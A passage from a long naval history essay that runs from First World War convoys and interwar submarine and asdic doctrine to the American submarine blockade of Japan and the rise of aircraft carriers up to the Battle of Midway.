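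Convoys also made good use of scarce destroyers. Under an Admiralty plan of August 1917, destroyers would escort an outward convoy through the danger zone, leave it at dusk and meet a homeward convoy the next day, so each trip would protect two convoys (*British Admiralty to Vice Admiral Sir Lewis Bayly, Commander, Southern Ireland*, Naval History and Heritage Command).

Convoy was not the only reason Germany failed. Holtzendorff's forecast of sinkings proved accurate, since the U-boats averaged about 630,000 tons a month for four months and 506,000 for the next two. But Britain was still fighting on 1 August 1917, the date by which he had expected it to give in, and by then ocean convoys had barely begun. He had misjudged how Britain would respond. Neutral ships went back to sea after some hesitation, which raised the sinkings Germany needed to about 900,000 tons a month. The British government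 had farmers plough up grassland, mixed other grains into bread and gave food cargoes priority. Four ships could carry a day's grain for the whole country. Convoys then kept the campaign from succeeding over a longer period.

### Why did the Royal Navy wait?

More than two years passed between Germany's first submarine blockade and the decision to adopt convoys. In *We Cannot Go On* (*Security Studies*, 2010), the political scientist Gautam Mukunda explains the delay using disruptive innovation, Clayton Christensen's theory of why successful companies lose to newcomers. Pierce, a US Navy captain who applies similar ideas to armed forces, calls an innovation "sustaining" if it helps a force perform its existing missions better and "disruptive" if it changes those missions. In Mukunda's account, the Royal Navy was good at sustaining innovation because it knew what it wanted from a battle fleet,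 but the same priorities made it slow to deal with a threat that bypassed the fleet.

Much of the evidence fits, including the navy's preference for hunting submarines. Early in 1918 the Admiralty printed a mathematical analysis of convoy defence by Appleyard, a wartime reserve officer who was an electrical engineer in civilian life, but nobody acted on it. Waters found it in the vaults after the Second World War.

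Other historians reject the view that the Royal Navy had neglected to protect trade. From 1901 the Admiralty feared that Germany would arm its fast Atlantic liners and send them to raid British shipping. It paid Cunard a large subsidy to build two even faster liners, including the *Lusitania*, to hunt them down. It set up an intelligence network to route merchant ships away from raiders, and after 1911 it began a programme to arm merchant ships. Between 1912 and 1914 the navy also worked out how to use aircraft against submarines, as Defence in Depth's *Keeping the Genie in the Bottle* (2016) records. The article *Continuity and Change* disputes more generally that new technology was the main driver of British naval strategy in these years, though its main example is the battlecruiser, a fast, lightly armoured capital ship.

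This planning shows that the Admiralty had thought about trade defence, but it does less to weaken Mukunda's argument, because the navy had prepared for surface raiders, which faster warships could chase and sink in the usual way. It is unfair to blame the Admiralty for not foreseeing a submarine campaign that the German admiralty had not planned either. It is harder to explain why the British Admiralty kept hunting submarines in 1915 and 1916, when the hunt was plainly not working.

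Two more ordinary explanations are that the Admiralty had the wrong shipping figures and that it was short of escorts. American entry eased the escort shortage. Six US destroyers reached Ireland early in May 1917, and about 35 were in European waters by early July. Holtzendorff's dismissal of convoys is also a problem for Mukunda's argument, because the German navy had so much to gain from submarines and still misjudged convoys just as badly.

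Still, a shortage of escorts does not explain why the Admiralty took so long to count its own ships. Waters writes that the prime minister, David Lloyd George, installed a railway statistician in the Admiralty in April 1917 because none of the admirals knew what was happening to ships at sea. Waters is openly hostile to the Admiralty, and historians still argue over how much Lloyd George had to force it to act. But the figures were there for Henderson and Dewar to find. The losses of early 1917 made the Admiralty look, and it would probably have looked sooner if it had cared as much about arriving cargoes as about enemy warships.

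### What the campaign cost Germany

Submarines sank ships without warning, which led Britain to seek a ban on submarines after the war and was a primary cause of America's declaration of war on 6 April 1917. Uhlig thinks that without the Americans, the war would probably have ended in a standoff on the Western Front and a negotiated peace.

Germany also timed the unrestricted campaign very badly. The Russian monarchy fell within weeks of its launch, and mutinies broke out in the French army that spring. German leaders could not have foreseen either event in January, but if they had waited a few months, they would have had much less reason to gamble.

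Holtzendorff was right that American soldiers would be slow to arrive. Only 225,000 had landed in France by the end of 1917. But by the summer of 1918 they were coming at 10,000 a day, and U-boats sank none of the troop transports on the way to France. Nearly half of the soldiers the US Navy carried sailed in eighteen large German ships that Holtzendorff had expected their crews to disable.

The prospect of American forces arriving pushed Germany into a second gamble, an offensive in spring 1918 that used up its best troops without breaking the Allied armies. At the end of September, its generals told the emperor that the war was lost.

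## Why did most navies misjudge the submarine again after 1918?

After the armistice the Allied navies could closely examine Germany's submarines. The US Navy found that the surrendered boats went faster and further than its own newest ones, carried almost twice as many weapons and dived four times as quickly, according to an article on American submarine design from the U.S. Naval Institute. American submarine officers wanted boats like these, but the navy's engineers examined the German boats and thought they were badly flawed. *In the Shadow of the Fleet* (Brady, 2002) describes how the two groups quarrelled over this for years. In the early 1920s the Krupp shipyard in Kiel offered the navy its plans and its chief designer's services for about $500,000. The General Board, the committee of admirals that recommended ship types, considered the offer for five months and refused.

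Navies disagreed even more about what the U-boat campaign had proved. Herwig's *Innovation ignored* covers Germany, Britain and the United States from 1919 to 1939. All three had fought in that campaign, yet by the late 1930s each was again preparing mainly for battles between fleets.

### Britain's confidence in asdic

Britain had the most to fear from another submarine campaign, but it took comfort from asdic, an early form of sonar. Asdic sent a pulse of sound through the water and used the echo from a submerged hull to find the submarine's direction and distance. This was a real advance on the patrols of 1917, which had searched by eye.

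In 1937 Britain's Naval Staff claimed that asdic, an early form of sonar, would largely end submarines' ability to hide. It also concluded that Britain's defeat in the last war had been "not quite so near as it appeared then". Williamson Murray, who cites both statements in a 1981 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, finds that the navy had tested its anti-submarine methods only by day, in good weather, in small areas and for short periods. Its exercises dealt almost entirely with protecting the battle fleet, and it did little to prepare to defend slow merchant convoys.

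The navy also assumed that submarines would attack while submerged, where asdic could find them. Submarines on the surface at night were hard to see, and asdic was useless against them. In 1938 the naval writer Russell Grenfell warned that Britain was building too many battleships and heavy cruisers and too few small ships for anti-submarine work. The Admiralty did not substantially enlarge its anti-submarine forces until 1939.

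Some historians defend the Admiralty. *Britain's Anti-Submarine Capability, 1919-1939* disputes the common belief that it failed to anticipate the U-boat threat. Planners in the late 1930s expected to face Germany, Italy and Japan at once and intended to send a fleet to the Far East, for which they needed battleships. Britain also put its merchant ships into convoy at the start of the Second World War, whereas in the First it had waited more than two years. The Admiralty had not forgotten 1917, but it never tested asdic, an effective device for detecting submerged submarines, under the conditions an intelligent enemy would choose.

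### Germany believes the British

German admirals undervalued submarines between the wars, although they had more reason than anyone to remember what submarines could do. The peace treaty had forbidden Germany to own any, so few officers who reached senior rank in those years had served in them. Murray adds that building the "pocket battleships", which were heavily armed cruisers, gave the high command a stake in large surface ships. Its Z Plan of 1938–39 called for ten battleships and four aircraft carriers, along with submarines. Even for attacking trade, the admirals preferred surface raiders, because a few raiders had done well in the First World War.

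The German navy also believed what the British said about asdic. A high command study of October 1938 concluded that a submarine offensive against Britain was unlikely to have great success, and another in 1939 called torpedo attacks on a convoy impossible. The staff expected submarines to scout for the fleet and attack warships, which they had rarely managed to do between 1914 and 1918.

The developers of asdic had assured the British government that it would defeat any U-boat, which helped persuade Britain to accept a German submarine force again in 1935, as the Naval Submarine League recounts. The same confidence then discouraged Germany from building many submarines, and this probably protected British shipping in 1939 more than asdic itself did.

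Karl Dönitz, who took charge of the new U-boat force, disagreed with his superiors. Convoys had made ships harder to find in 1917 and 1918, so he looked for a way to make convoys easier to find and harder to defend. He planned to spread boats across a convoy's likely route. The first to sight the convoy would report it by radio, and headquarters would direct the others towards it. They would attack at night and on the surface, where a U-boat could use its diesel engines and outrun most merchant ships. An escort could drive off a single submarine, but a convoy would have too few escorts to hold off a group. Dönitz drilled his crews in these methods before the war.

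Dönitz did not get the submarines he wanted. He asked for many small boats so that he could keep as many as possible in the Atlantic, while the naval staff wanted large ones for reconnaissance and laying mines. This dispute almost stopped submarine construction in 1937. In August 1939 Dönitz calculated that a successful campaign against British trade needed 300 boats, of which 100 would be on patrol at any time.

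Germany went to war the next month with 57 submarines. Jones, in *A Hopeless Gambit?*, compares this with 106 in Italy, 96 in the United States, 79 in France, 62 in Britain and 60 in Japan. Only about 25 of the German boats were fit for the North Atlantic. By Dönitz's rule, about eight of these would be on patrol at a time, a quarter of the number around Britain in February 1917.

### An American submarine for the Pacific

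American submarines sank nothing in the First World War. The US Navy next wanted a "fleet submarine" that could keep up with its battleships, an idea it took partly from the British K class. The K-boats ran on steam because no diesel engine of the time could give them the 25 knots they needed. A K-boat took at least five minutes to put out its boilers, seal its funnels and dive, while a diesel boat took a minute or less. During one night exercise with the British fleet, six of the nine K-boats taking part were in collisions, and two sank with heavy loss of life.

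Captain Thomas Hart, a senior American submariner, helped persuade the General Board against steam-powered submarines. But the navy still wanted submarines to operate with the battle fleet, and in January 1925 a board of senior officers concluded that all submarines must be part of the fleet.

But Hart had written in 1919 that there was "no quicker or more effective method of defeating Japan" than cutting its sea communications, according to *Maritime Strategy Implications for the Fleet Submarine*, the Naval Submarine League's digest of an article by the historian John Talbott. The navy's war planners reached a similar view in 1920. Their plan for a war with Japan, War Plan Orange, would send the American fleet across the Pacific to defeat the Japanese fleet and end with a blockade. The submarines were far from ready for such a war. When Hart led ten of them from Connecticut to Manila in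 1921, they broke down repeatedly and straggled across a hundred miles of ocean.

A submarine for the Pacific had to cross the ocean and then stay at sea for weeks, far from any base. That took fuel, food, spare torpedoes and rugged machinery, and designers could make room for them only by giving up speed. The fleet wanted 21 knots or more, but engineers advised that 16 to 18 was enough to catch an average merchant ship. A boat that slow could not sail with battleships, so it would have to work alone. The admirals could accept this because War Plan Orange also needed scouts to watch Japanese harbours ahead of the fleet. A submarine capable of that could also sink merchant ships.

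Historians can argue about how accidental this was. Talbott thinks the submariners' requests came more from professional pride, interest in the problem and concern for their own safety than from any wish to get around official policy. Still, Hart had named Japanese commerce as the target from the beginning. The official plans of 1934 and 1936 instead gave submarines the jobs of watching harbours, attacking warships and defending Pearl Harbor. In 1936 the fleet's commander, Admiral Reeves, ruled out sending any submarine against trade routes early in a war.

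Submariners gained more influence in 1926, when the navy set up the Submarine Officers Conference, a group of officers who had served in the boats. Its first chairman, Commander John Hoover, reported that submarines much above 1,200 tons were inefficient and urged the navy to stop work on one or both of its latest very large boats. He did not get his way immediately. In 1931, after several years' experience with six large boats, another conference asked for smaller ones that could patrol for at least two months. Brady credits the Submarine Officers Conference with a decisive influence on later designs.

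The boats still needed a reliable engine. Submarines and locomotives both needed diesels weighing about 20 pounds per horsepower, but typical ones weighed at least 60. In 1932 Winton, a General Motors subsidiary, won the navy's competition for a submarine engine. The company exhibited two of the engines at the 1933 World's Fair in Chicago, where mechanics hidden in the basement worked on them after hours. Ralph Budd, who ran a struggling railway, saw them and chose the Winton engine for a new lightweight train. On 26 May 1934 the train travelled between Denver and Chicago in just over thirteen hours, roughly twice as fast as any earlier train.

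General Motors now had a market large enough to justify fixing the engine's many faults, and the engine's successors powered about half of the American submarines of the Second World War. Brady thinks the navy would have waited much longer for good engines without the railways. The crew of the submarine *Porpoise* traded spare parts with the Boston and Maine Railroad.

Junior officers solved other problems. Submarines fired torpedoes with compressed air, and the bubbles gave away their position. Lieutenant Marshall Dana designed a valve that vented the air back into the boat. Around 1932 Lieutenant Commander Olton Bennehoff built a rough computer for aiming torpedoes at moving ships. It was too big to fit through his submarine's hatches, but the navy moved him to its weapons bureau to continue the work, and two companies competed to develop it. Neither Germany nor Japan had a comparable computer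 during the war.

From 1933 the US Navy ordered a few submarines every year and used the crews' complaints to revise the next year's design. By 1941 this had produced the *Gato* class, which was faster and carried more torpedoes than the nearest German equivalent. It also had air conditioning, which was important on two-month patrols in the tropics.

The US Navy's submarine training was much worse than its boats. Annual fleet exercises convinced officers that aircraft and sonar could easily find a submarine. Hoffman (2016), in *The American Wolf Packs*, reports that one commander threatened to dismiss any captain whose periscope was sighted, even in a drill. Captains learned to stay deep and aim by sound, a method of doubtful value with the equipment they had. The navy neglected night practice because it considered it unsafe, and its war games never included a campaign against Japanese shipping.

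Officers in these navies agreed on how many ships the U-boats had sunk, but the lessons they drew depended largely on where they served. Dönitz and Hart, both submariners, saw submarines as a way to cut off an island nation's supplies. Admirals with fleets to protect saw a danger that asdic, aircraft and good escorts had since reduced. They could therefore accept everything that had happened in 1917 and still believe it would not happen again. Testing that belief would have required demanding trials against officers like Dönitz, who were trying to get around these countermeasures.

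### The order of 7 December 1941

The United States had gone to war in 1917 largely because Germany was waging unrestricted submarine warfare. But at 5:52 p.m. Washington time on the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor, about four and a half hours after it began, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, ordered his forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". Hart, by now an admiral commanding the Asiatic Fleet, had given the same order about two hours after the first strike, without consulting anyone, according to a review published by the Naval Submarine League.

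The speed of the order suggests that the navy's leaders had already decided. Holwitt (2009) concludes in *Execute Against Japan*, a history of the decision, that it fitted more than thirty years of American planning. The planners had always meant to blockade Japan, but with surface ships that would stop and search merchant vessels. After Pearl Harbor they lacked the ships and advance bases to do this, but they had submarines. In 1939, strategists at the Naval War College had already proposed "war zones" around the fleet in which submarines could attack freely.

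The captains knew little of this. One of them, Dick Voge, later wrote that the order was "as startling as the Japanese attack". According to The Strategy Bridge, naval leaders avoided preparing openly because it would have caused an outcry at home and abroad. The secrecy meant that nobody could write doctrine or train crews for a mission that the navy officially rejected. In April 1944, after more than two years of sinking merchant ships without warning, the navy reissued legal instructions that still bound submarines to the prize rules.

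### Torpedoes and captains

The submarines' Mark 14 torpedo did not work. It was supposed to explode underneath a ship and break its keel, using a device that sensed the ship's magnetic field. Each torpedo cost more than $10,000, when a new car cost about $700. To save money, the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for weapons, never tested the magnetic device with a live warhead, and crews never practised with live torpedoes.

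In combat the torpedoes ran too deep. The magnetic device often set them off early. When a torpedo did strike a ship, the firing pin of the backup contact device often failed. On 23 July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* fired fifteen torpedoes at a large unescorted tanker. Twelve hit but only one exploded, and the tanker escaped.

For months the Bureau blamed the captains' aim for the torpedo failures. Admiral Charles Lockwood, who took over the Pacific Fleet's submarines in February 1943, had his staff fire torpedoes through fishing nets and at underwater cliffs, and drop them from a height. They found the faults one at a time through these tests. On 30 September 1943, almost 22 months into the war, the *Barb* became the first American submarine to leave on patrol with a full load of reliable torpedoes.

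The navy's organization made the delay worse. Its aviators had their own bureau in Washington, but submariners had nobody there with the authority to speak for all of them or to overrule the weapons experts.

The captains were a problem too. By the end of 1942 the navy had removed 30 per cent of them, according to Vandenengel's *Where to Point the Periscope* (2021). The political scientist Stephen Rosen, in *New Blood for the Submarine Force*, treats this turnover as wartime innovation. Brent Powers, a naval officer who draws on Rosen, writes that the force's leaders first circulated bulletins urging captains to be more aggressive, with little effect. They then began to dismiss captains who sank too little over two patrols. They never found a good way to pick successful captains in advance, so they replaced the ones who failed.

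Dudley Morton, the best known of the new captains, took over the *Wahoo* after its first captain proved too cautious. In January 1943 he entered a Japanese-held harbour in New Guinea, navigating by an enlarged almanac map, and torpedoed a destroyer at point-blank range, damaging it badly. Holwitt credits him with changing the mood of the force. Morton sank 19 ships in ten months before he was killed.

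The yearly totals show how long all of this took.

| Year | Ships sunk by US submarines | US submarines lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 180 | 7 |
| 1943 | 335 | 15 |
| 1944 | 603 | 19 |

Powers considers the objection that good torpedoes and intelligence would have produced these results whoever was in command. Codebreakers were telling submarines where to find Japanese merchant ships, and sinkings rose sharply after the navy repaired the torpedoes. But sinkings had already risen by 86 per cent in 1943, when most patrols still carried faulty torpedoes. The submarine force was also growing, so the table doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Powers reasonably points out that intelligence could direct a submarine to the right area, but the captain still had to find the ships and attack them.

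Where the boats went also mattered. In 1942 only 15 per cent of patrols went to the waters near Japan and Taiwan, but they accounted for 45 per cent of the sinkings. On average, a patrol there sank four to five times as many ships as one elsewhere. The other boats were watching distant islands, carrying ammunition or landing raiders.

### The blockade of Japan

Japan made the campaign easier. It entered the war with about 6 million tons of merchant shipping, and the armed forces took nearly two-thirds of it. Its navy largely neglected to protect trade, although it had the same evidence from the First World War as other navies, and it did not begin systematic convoys until March 1944. Holwitt suggests that the bad American torpedoes had misled the Japanese into thinking submarines were a minor threat.

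American submarines sank 1,113 Japanese merchant ships, totalling nearly 4.8 million tons, and 201 warships. The submarine force had about 2 per cent of the US Navy's people but sank 55 per cent of all the Japanese ships lost in the war. By early 1945 almost no oil was reaching Japan from Southeast Asia, and by the end of the war Japan had about 700,000 tons of usable shipping left.

About 3,500 of the 16,000 Americans who went to sea in submarines died. About 27,000 Japanese merchant sailors were killed, and hunger and related diseases became the main cause of death among Japanese troops overseas. Many civilians in Japan were malnourished before American bombers destroyed the industrial cities.

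### The Atlantic

German submarines sank 2,828 ships totaling 14.7 million tons, far more shipping than American submarines sank, but they still failed. Germany lost 785 submarines and about 34,000 men. It sank fewer than four ships per submarine lost, while the Americans sank about 27 per submarine lost between 1942 and 1944.

The two campaigns faced very different opponents. Britain and the United States could build merchant ships in enormous numbers, and they used scientists, aircraft and escorts to protect them. In July 1941 the German naval staff estimated that it had to sink at least 800,000 tons of shipping a month for a long period to bring Britain to terms, more than Holtzendorff had asked for in 1916.

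Attacking on the surface at night had let U-boats evade asdic, but it exposed them to radar and aircraft, which Jones considers probably the most important single factor in their defeat. The Allies also read many of the radio signals that Dönitz needed to gather his groups, and routed convoys around the groups. When the US Navy began using its own submarine groups in October 1943, it put a commander at sea with three or four boats to run the attack, partly to reduce radio traffic.

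Germany's leaders never gave the U-boat campaign the resources it needed. The whole navy seldom received more than about 15 per cent of war production, and Hitler cared most about conquering the east. In 1940 the invasion of Norway took nearly every available U-boat, and Atlantic patrols almost stopped for three months.

Jones argues that the U-boat campaign may have been less of a failure than it looks, because it cost Germany comparatively little and forced its enemies to spend so much. That is a fair point about resources, but Dönitz had aimed to bring Britain to terms and never came close. Jones also criticizes him for attacking with only two dozen boats in 1939, which may have alerted the Allies to the danger years before he had enough submarines to fight an effective campaign.

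Germany gave U-boat construction high priority only in 1943. This led to a new type with much greater underwater speed, which shipyards were producing in large numbers by late 1944, but none of these boats ever fired a torpedo at an enemy ship.

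## How did aircraft carriers displace battleships?

By the end of 1918, submarines had sunk thousands of ships and most navies still misjudged them, while aircraft carriers had done almost nothing. Admiral Sir David Beatty, who commanded the British fleet, planned to attack the German fleet in harbour with torpedo planes. But HMS *Argus*, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, was still on sea trials when the war ended, according to Invention & Technology's *How They Got Planes On Ship*. By the middle of 1942, American and Japanese carriers were fighting battles in which the opposing ships never saw each other. Britain, which had invented the carrier, had fallen behind both countries.

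*Interwar Innovation in Three Navies* (Hone and Mandeles, 1987) compares the American, Japanese and British navies from 1919, when all three had to fit aircraft into their doctrine and organization while governments cut naval spending and signed arms treaties. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Marcus Jones, 2026) cites it for what is now the usual view, that the American and Japanese navies took up carrier aviation while the Royal Navy lost its early lead because it failed to adapt its command structure and doctrine. This is broadly right, though neither the American nor the Japanese navy had given up on battleships by December 1941.

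The Washington Treaty of 1922 helped both the United States and Japan develop carriers. It limited battleships and carriers, but it let each country turn two unfinished battlecruisers into carriers of 33,000 tons, far larger than any then afloat. In *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (1997), van Tol, a US Navy commander, writes that without the treaty the American pair, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, would have entered service as battlecruisers, and that a battleship race with Britain might have used up the money for carriers.

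### Games, trials and exercises in the US Navy

The US Navy began working out its carrier doctrine in war games at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. The college's president, Admiral Sims, insisted that the games' rules rest on real data, and aviators kept the college supplied with figures.

Players in the US Navy's war games found that a carrier's striking power comes in pulses. A battleship can keep firing until it runs out of shells, but a carrier launches its aircraft, waits for them to return and then has to refuel and rearm them. The number of aircraft it can get into the air at once therefore matters most. A carrier that strikes first can also wreck an enemy carrier's flight deck before the enemy aircraft take off, so the enemy's carriers are the most urgent target. Van Tol finds that by 1923 the navy was using the results of these games to design fleet exercises and warships,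 and using results from the exercises to revise the rules of the games. However, the Americans knew so little about Japanese naval aviation that they usually gave it the same characteristics as their own in the games.

Captain Joseph Reeves, an expert on battleship gunnery, ran the college's tactics department before he took command of the battle fleet's aircraft squadrons in October 1925. The navy's only carrier at the time was the small, experimental *Langley*. According to Wildenberg's *Midway* (2005), Reeves was surprised to learn that the ship had never had more than six aircraft in the air at once.

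The *Langley*'s crew followed British practice and took each aircraft down to the hangar after it landed, so that the next pilot had a clear deck and could fly off and try again if he missed the arresting wires. This took about five minutes per aircraft, according to Naval Gazing (2024), a specialist blog. Reeves had the crew park each aircraft at the forward end of the deck instead, behind a barrier that would stop any pilot who missed the wires. In June 1926 the navy reported that the barrier worked, according to HistoryCentral, a website that reproduces the navy's aviation chronology. The new method cut the interval between landings to about thirty seconds. At those rates, 36 aircraft could land in 18 minutes instead of three hours. Under the old method, the last of them would probably have run out of fuel before landing.

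The pilots protested, since missing the wires now meant hitting the barrier. Reeves kept going.

| Date | Aircraft operating from the *Langley* |
|---|---|
| Late 1925 | 6 in the air at once |
| February 1926 | 16 in the air at once |
| Early 1927 | 22 in the air at once |
| April 1928 | 42 on board, 36 of them on the flight deck |

The last row gives the number of aircraft on board, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Still, the hangar no longer limited how many aircraft a carrier could carry. Reeves at first wanted the extra aircraft mainly to defend the fleet against bombers, and only later to mount large attacks.

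The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* joined the annual fleet exercises, called Fleet Problems, in January 1929, on opposing sides. On 26 January the *Saratoga* launched 83 aircraft in a mock raid on the Panama Canal, more than any carrier had launched before. In 1932 the *Lexington* carried out a mock air attack on Pearl Harbor. Carriers also fought each other in these exercises, and time after time the one that struck first won. By the mid-1930s American aviators took it for granted that their first job was to find and destroy the enemy's carriers, although the navy did not write this into its doctrine until 1941. For this they developed the scout bomber, an aircraft no other navy had, which could search for a carrier and dive-bomb it on sight.

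Most admirals did not conclude that the battleship was obsolete. According to a 1996 U.S. Naval Institute article, the exercises centred on a decisive battle between lines of battleships, with carriers scouting to make sure it took place. Jones finds that the official reports on the Panama and Pearl Harbor raids focused on operational shortcomings. As late as 1939, Admiral Ernest King, himself an aviator, warned against using carriers for sustained strikes.

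Some of this caution was reasonable. In the 1920s carrier aircraft could not lift a bomb that would sink a battleship, and torpedo planes had to approach so low and slowly that attacking a well-armed ship was almost suicidal. The General Board warned against changing the navy's practice based on "mere theories" about untried weapons.

It is harder to see why the navy did so little in the 1930s to work out how several carriers should fight together. Van Tol finds no record of war games on this at Newport, even though Reeves rose to command the whole fleet. Holland, a retired rear admiral, disagrees in *Preparing for War*. He lists multi-carrier formations among the principles the navy had developed before the war, and King did exercise four carriers together in early 1939. But the American carriers' poor coordination in 1942 suggests van Tol is closer to the truth.

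### Moffett's bureau and the law of 1926

Successful exercises alone would not have kept aircraft in the navy. In the early 1920s the army general Billy Mitchell was campaigning for an independent air force and arguing loudly that aircraft had made battleships obsolete. The navy gained its own Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921, and Rear Admiral William Moffett ran it until his death in 1933. He had commanded a battleship and held the Medal of Honor, so other admirals could hardly dismiss him as an enthusiast. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he had once told a young aviator that anyone who flew was crazy or foolish.

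Submariners had nothing like this bureau. *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011) describes how it set the requirements for new aircraft, budgeted for them, paid for research, ran a factory in Philadelphia, and controlled aviators' training and, to some degree, their promotion. Moffett could therefore pay for better engines and arresting gear without defending each item every year against the rest of the navy. He knowingly accepted a high rate of damage to aircraft in training, protected Reeves from interference, and courted Congress and the press.

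Aviators still had limited career prospects. A pilot could expect to fly for only a few years, and the Naval History and Heritage Command notes that aviators in these years were frustrated at having few chances to command. On 24 June 1926 Congress reserved command of carriers for naval aviators and naval aviation observers. The same act set a target of 1,000 useful aircraft within five years.

The word "observers" was important because officers such as Reeves, who were too senior to start again as pilots, could qualify for aviation commands through a short observers' course (Naval Gazing, 2025). The law therefore gave young pilots a route to high rank and drew established gunnery officers into aviation. In the same year, the navy began giving every new Naval Academy graduate 25 hours of flight instruction. Aviation became a normal part of a naval officer's career, though there were never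 enough senior posts for all the pilots.

The navy did not give up battleships to build carriers. In January 1925 a board under Admiral Edward Eberle spent most of its report on the importance of the battleship, but recommended building as many carriers as the treaty allowed, according to HistoryCentral. Osprey Publishing's *The 1941 Pacific Fleet and Naval Aviation* goes further, arguing that by 1940 the navy saw the carrier as its future. It notes that the eight battleships ordered between 1935 and 1940 replaced old ones, while new carriers would add to the existing seven. But an act of 1940 also authorized seven more battleships, which suggests the navy did not consider them obsolete.

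### Britain's divided control

The Royal Air Force (RAF), founded in April 1918, absorbed the Royal Navy's aircraft and airmen. The two services shared what became the Fleet Air Arm until 1939, when the navy recovered full control of its carrier aircraft. Under this arrangement, the navy ran the ships, while the RAF oversaw pilot training and the design and purchase of aircraft.

Officers were probably the greatest loss. Most of the men who had experimented with carrier attacks during the war moved to the RAF, where promotion depended on believing in long-range bombing. The Royal Navy therefore had no aviators rising to admiral and nobody in the position of Moffett or Reeves, and its ambitious young officers had better routes to the top than flying.

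The arrangement also gave a British carrier captain little power to copy what Reeves had done on the *Langley*, because his pilots could complain to their own superiors about a dangerous new procedure. The captain also did not need any background in aviation.

By the late 1930s, British naval aircraft were generally slower and less capable than American or Japanese ones. The RAF had little money, and whatever it spent on naval aircraft it could not spend on bombers. It also consistently opposed increasing the number of aircraft that carriers could hold. Because the navy expected few aircraft, it had less reason to find ways of operating more of them.

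British doctrine was for carrier aircraft to find the enemy fleet, slow it down and then direct the battleships' guns. *Introduction of Aircraft Carriers into the Royal Navy*, an article in a British naval journal, traces this to the airships that the navy ordered in 1908 to scout for the fleet. The navy first bought aircraft as auxiliaries and found it hard to see them as anything else for the next 35 years.

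The RAF was only partly to blame. Because Britain had taken an early lead, it had several carriers built before anyone understood what a carrier needed, and it could not afford to replace them. The *Eagle* could keep only six aircraft in the air at once, so designers gave the next three ships two hangars and a second, smaller flight deck, but the idea failed. Van Tol also thinks the Royal Navy was more hierarchical than the US Navy and had no equivalent of Newport, where a captain could change his mind after losing a war game.

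British doctrine also had some merit. In May 1941, biplanes from the carrier *Ark Royal* damaged the rudder of the German battleship *Bismarck*, which allowed British battleships to catch and sink it the next morning.

### Japan's massed carriers

Japan learned from Britain at first. British experts helped to design its first carrier, the *Hōshō*, and an unofficial British mission arrived in 1921 to train Japanese naval airmen. Wildenberg thinks this contact may also explain why Japan's first two large carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, had several stacked flight decks. These worked so badly that both ships had to be rebuilt in the mid-1930s, and the Japanese lost years in which they might have tried other ways of handling aircraft. They never adopted Reeves's practice of parking aircraft on the flight deck, so hangar space still limited how many aircraft a carrier could hold. On the eve of the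 war, a Japanese carrier typically operated 63 aircraft and an American one 72.

Japan's navy kept its own air arm and had more combat experience than the other two navies. Its pilots fought over China in 1932 and again from 1937, as Kowner recounts in *Passing the Baton*. The navy's leaders learned from that war that they had to gather aircraft in large numbers to win control of the air. But if the carriers sailed together to do this, a single enemy scout could find them all at once. At the end of 1940 the navy adopted a box formation, which let the carriers quickly combine their aircraft for an attack and share fighters for defence.

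In April 1941 the Japanese navy put all three of its carrier divisions into one command, the First Air Fleet. Neither the British nor the Americans had a comparable concentration of naval aircraft. But Japan had not changed its war plan or reorganized the rest of its navy around carriers. Admirals still expected to win a decisive battle between battleships, after carrier attacks had weakened the American fleet. The First Air Fleet also lacked the escorts and supply ships it needed to operate alone.

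### Taranto, Pearl Harbor and Midway

On the night of 11 November 1940, 21 biplanes from the British carrier HMS *Illustrious* raided the Italian harbour at Taranto, in the first large attack by carrier aircraft on a battle fleet. The British put three of Italy's six battleships out of action and lost two aircraft. Beatty had wanted to make a similar attack in 1918. The raid showed that even slow aircraft could cripple battleships at anchor, but not how they would do against ships at sea. Wildenberg gives the British some credit for preparing the way for Pearl Harbor. That seems fair, though Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the Japanese attack, drew on methods his own navy had already developed.

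On 7 December 1941 aircraft from six Japanese carriers sank or damaged all eight American battleships in Pearl Harbor. The American carriers were at sea. Three days later land-based Japanese naval aircraft sank two British capital ships under way off Malaya, which removed the objection that only ships in harbour were vulnerable.

Wildenberg says carriers became the US Navy's main striking force "by default". Pearl Harbor ended the argument about whether carriers should stay close to the battleships. By then, the navy already had the carriers, the aircraft and escorted task forces with their own oilers. If it had lost its battleships in 1925, it would have had nothing to replace them with.

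The loss of the battleships cannot explain everything the navy did next, either. By late May 1942 Admiral Chester Nimitz, the new commander in the Pacific, again had seven battleships available. He left them out of the defence of Midway, a small island base that Japan meant to capture, because they would have slowed his carriers and needed escorts that he wanted elsewhere. Yamamoto did take battleships to destroy any American ships that came out to fight, but he kept them far behind his four carriers.

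American codebreakers had given Nimitz good warning, and three carriers were waiting when the Japanese attacked Midway on 4 June. The Japanese relied mainly on a few floatplanes from their cruisers for scouting, and found the American ships late. Japanese crews were fuelling and arming aircraft in the hangars for another attack when American dive-bombers arrived at 10:22. Within minutes three Japanese carriers were on fire. The fourth, the *Hiryū*, disabled the *Yorktown* before American aircraft set it ablaze that afternoon. A Japanese submarine later sank the *Yorktown*.

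Wildenberg attributes the American victory at Midway to better doctrine. Years of mock duels had made American airmen determined to find the enemy's carriers and hit them first. The deck park gave each carrier an extra squadron of scout bombers, and the *Enterprise*'s scouts made up for the *Hornet*'s dive-bombers, which never found the enemy. With their usual complements, the three American carriers had 216 aircraft and the four Japanese carriers had 252, so the two sides were closer in aircraft than in ships. About 27 per cent of the bombs aimed at the Japanese carriers hit, compared with about 20 per cent in prewar exercises. The Japanese ships were easy targets because they had just turned into the wind, but the exercises had clearly been realistic enough to be useful.

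Peacetime practice had also left gaps, as Wildenberg acknowledges. American carriers launched all their aircraft at once, and the squadrons became separated on the long flight. The torpedo squadrons attacked almost alone and lost nearly all their aircraft. The Japanese were better at coordinating attacks, since each carrier contributed part of its aircraft to a combined strike. Doctrine explains why so many American dive-bombers were looking for carriers that morning, but two groups arrived at the same moment by luck, and codebreaking had put them within range. Wildenberg's argument also depends on hindsight about Japanese scouting. The historian Dallas Isom thinks the decisions of Admiral Chūichi Nagumo, who commanded the Japanese carriers, were reasonable, if unlucky.

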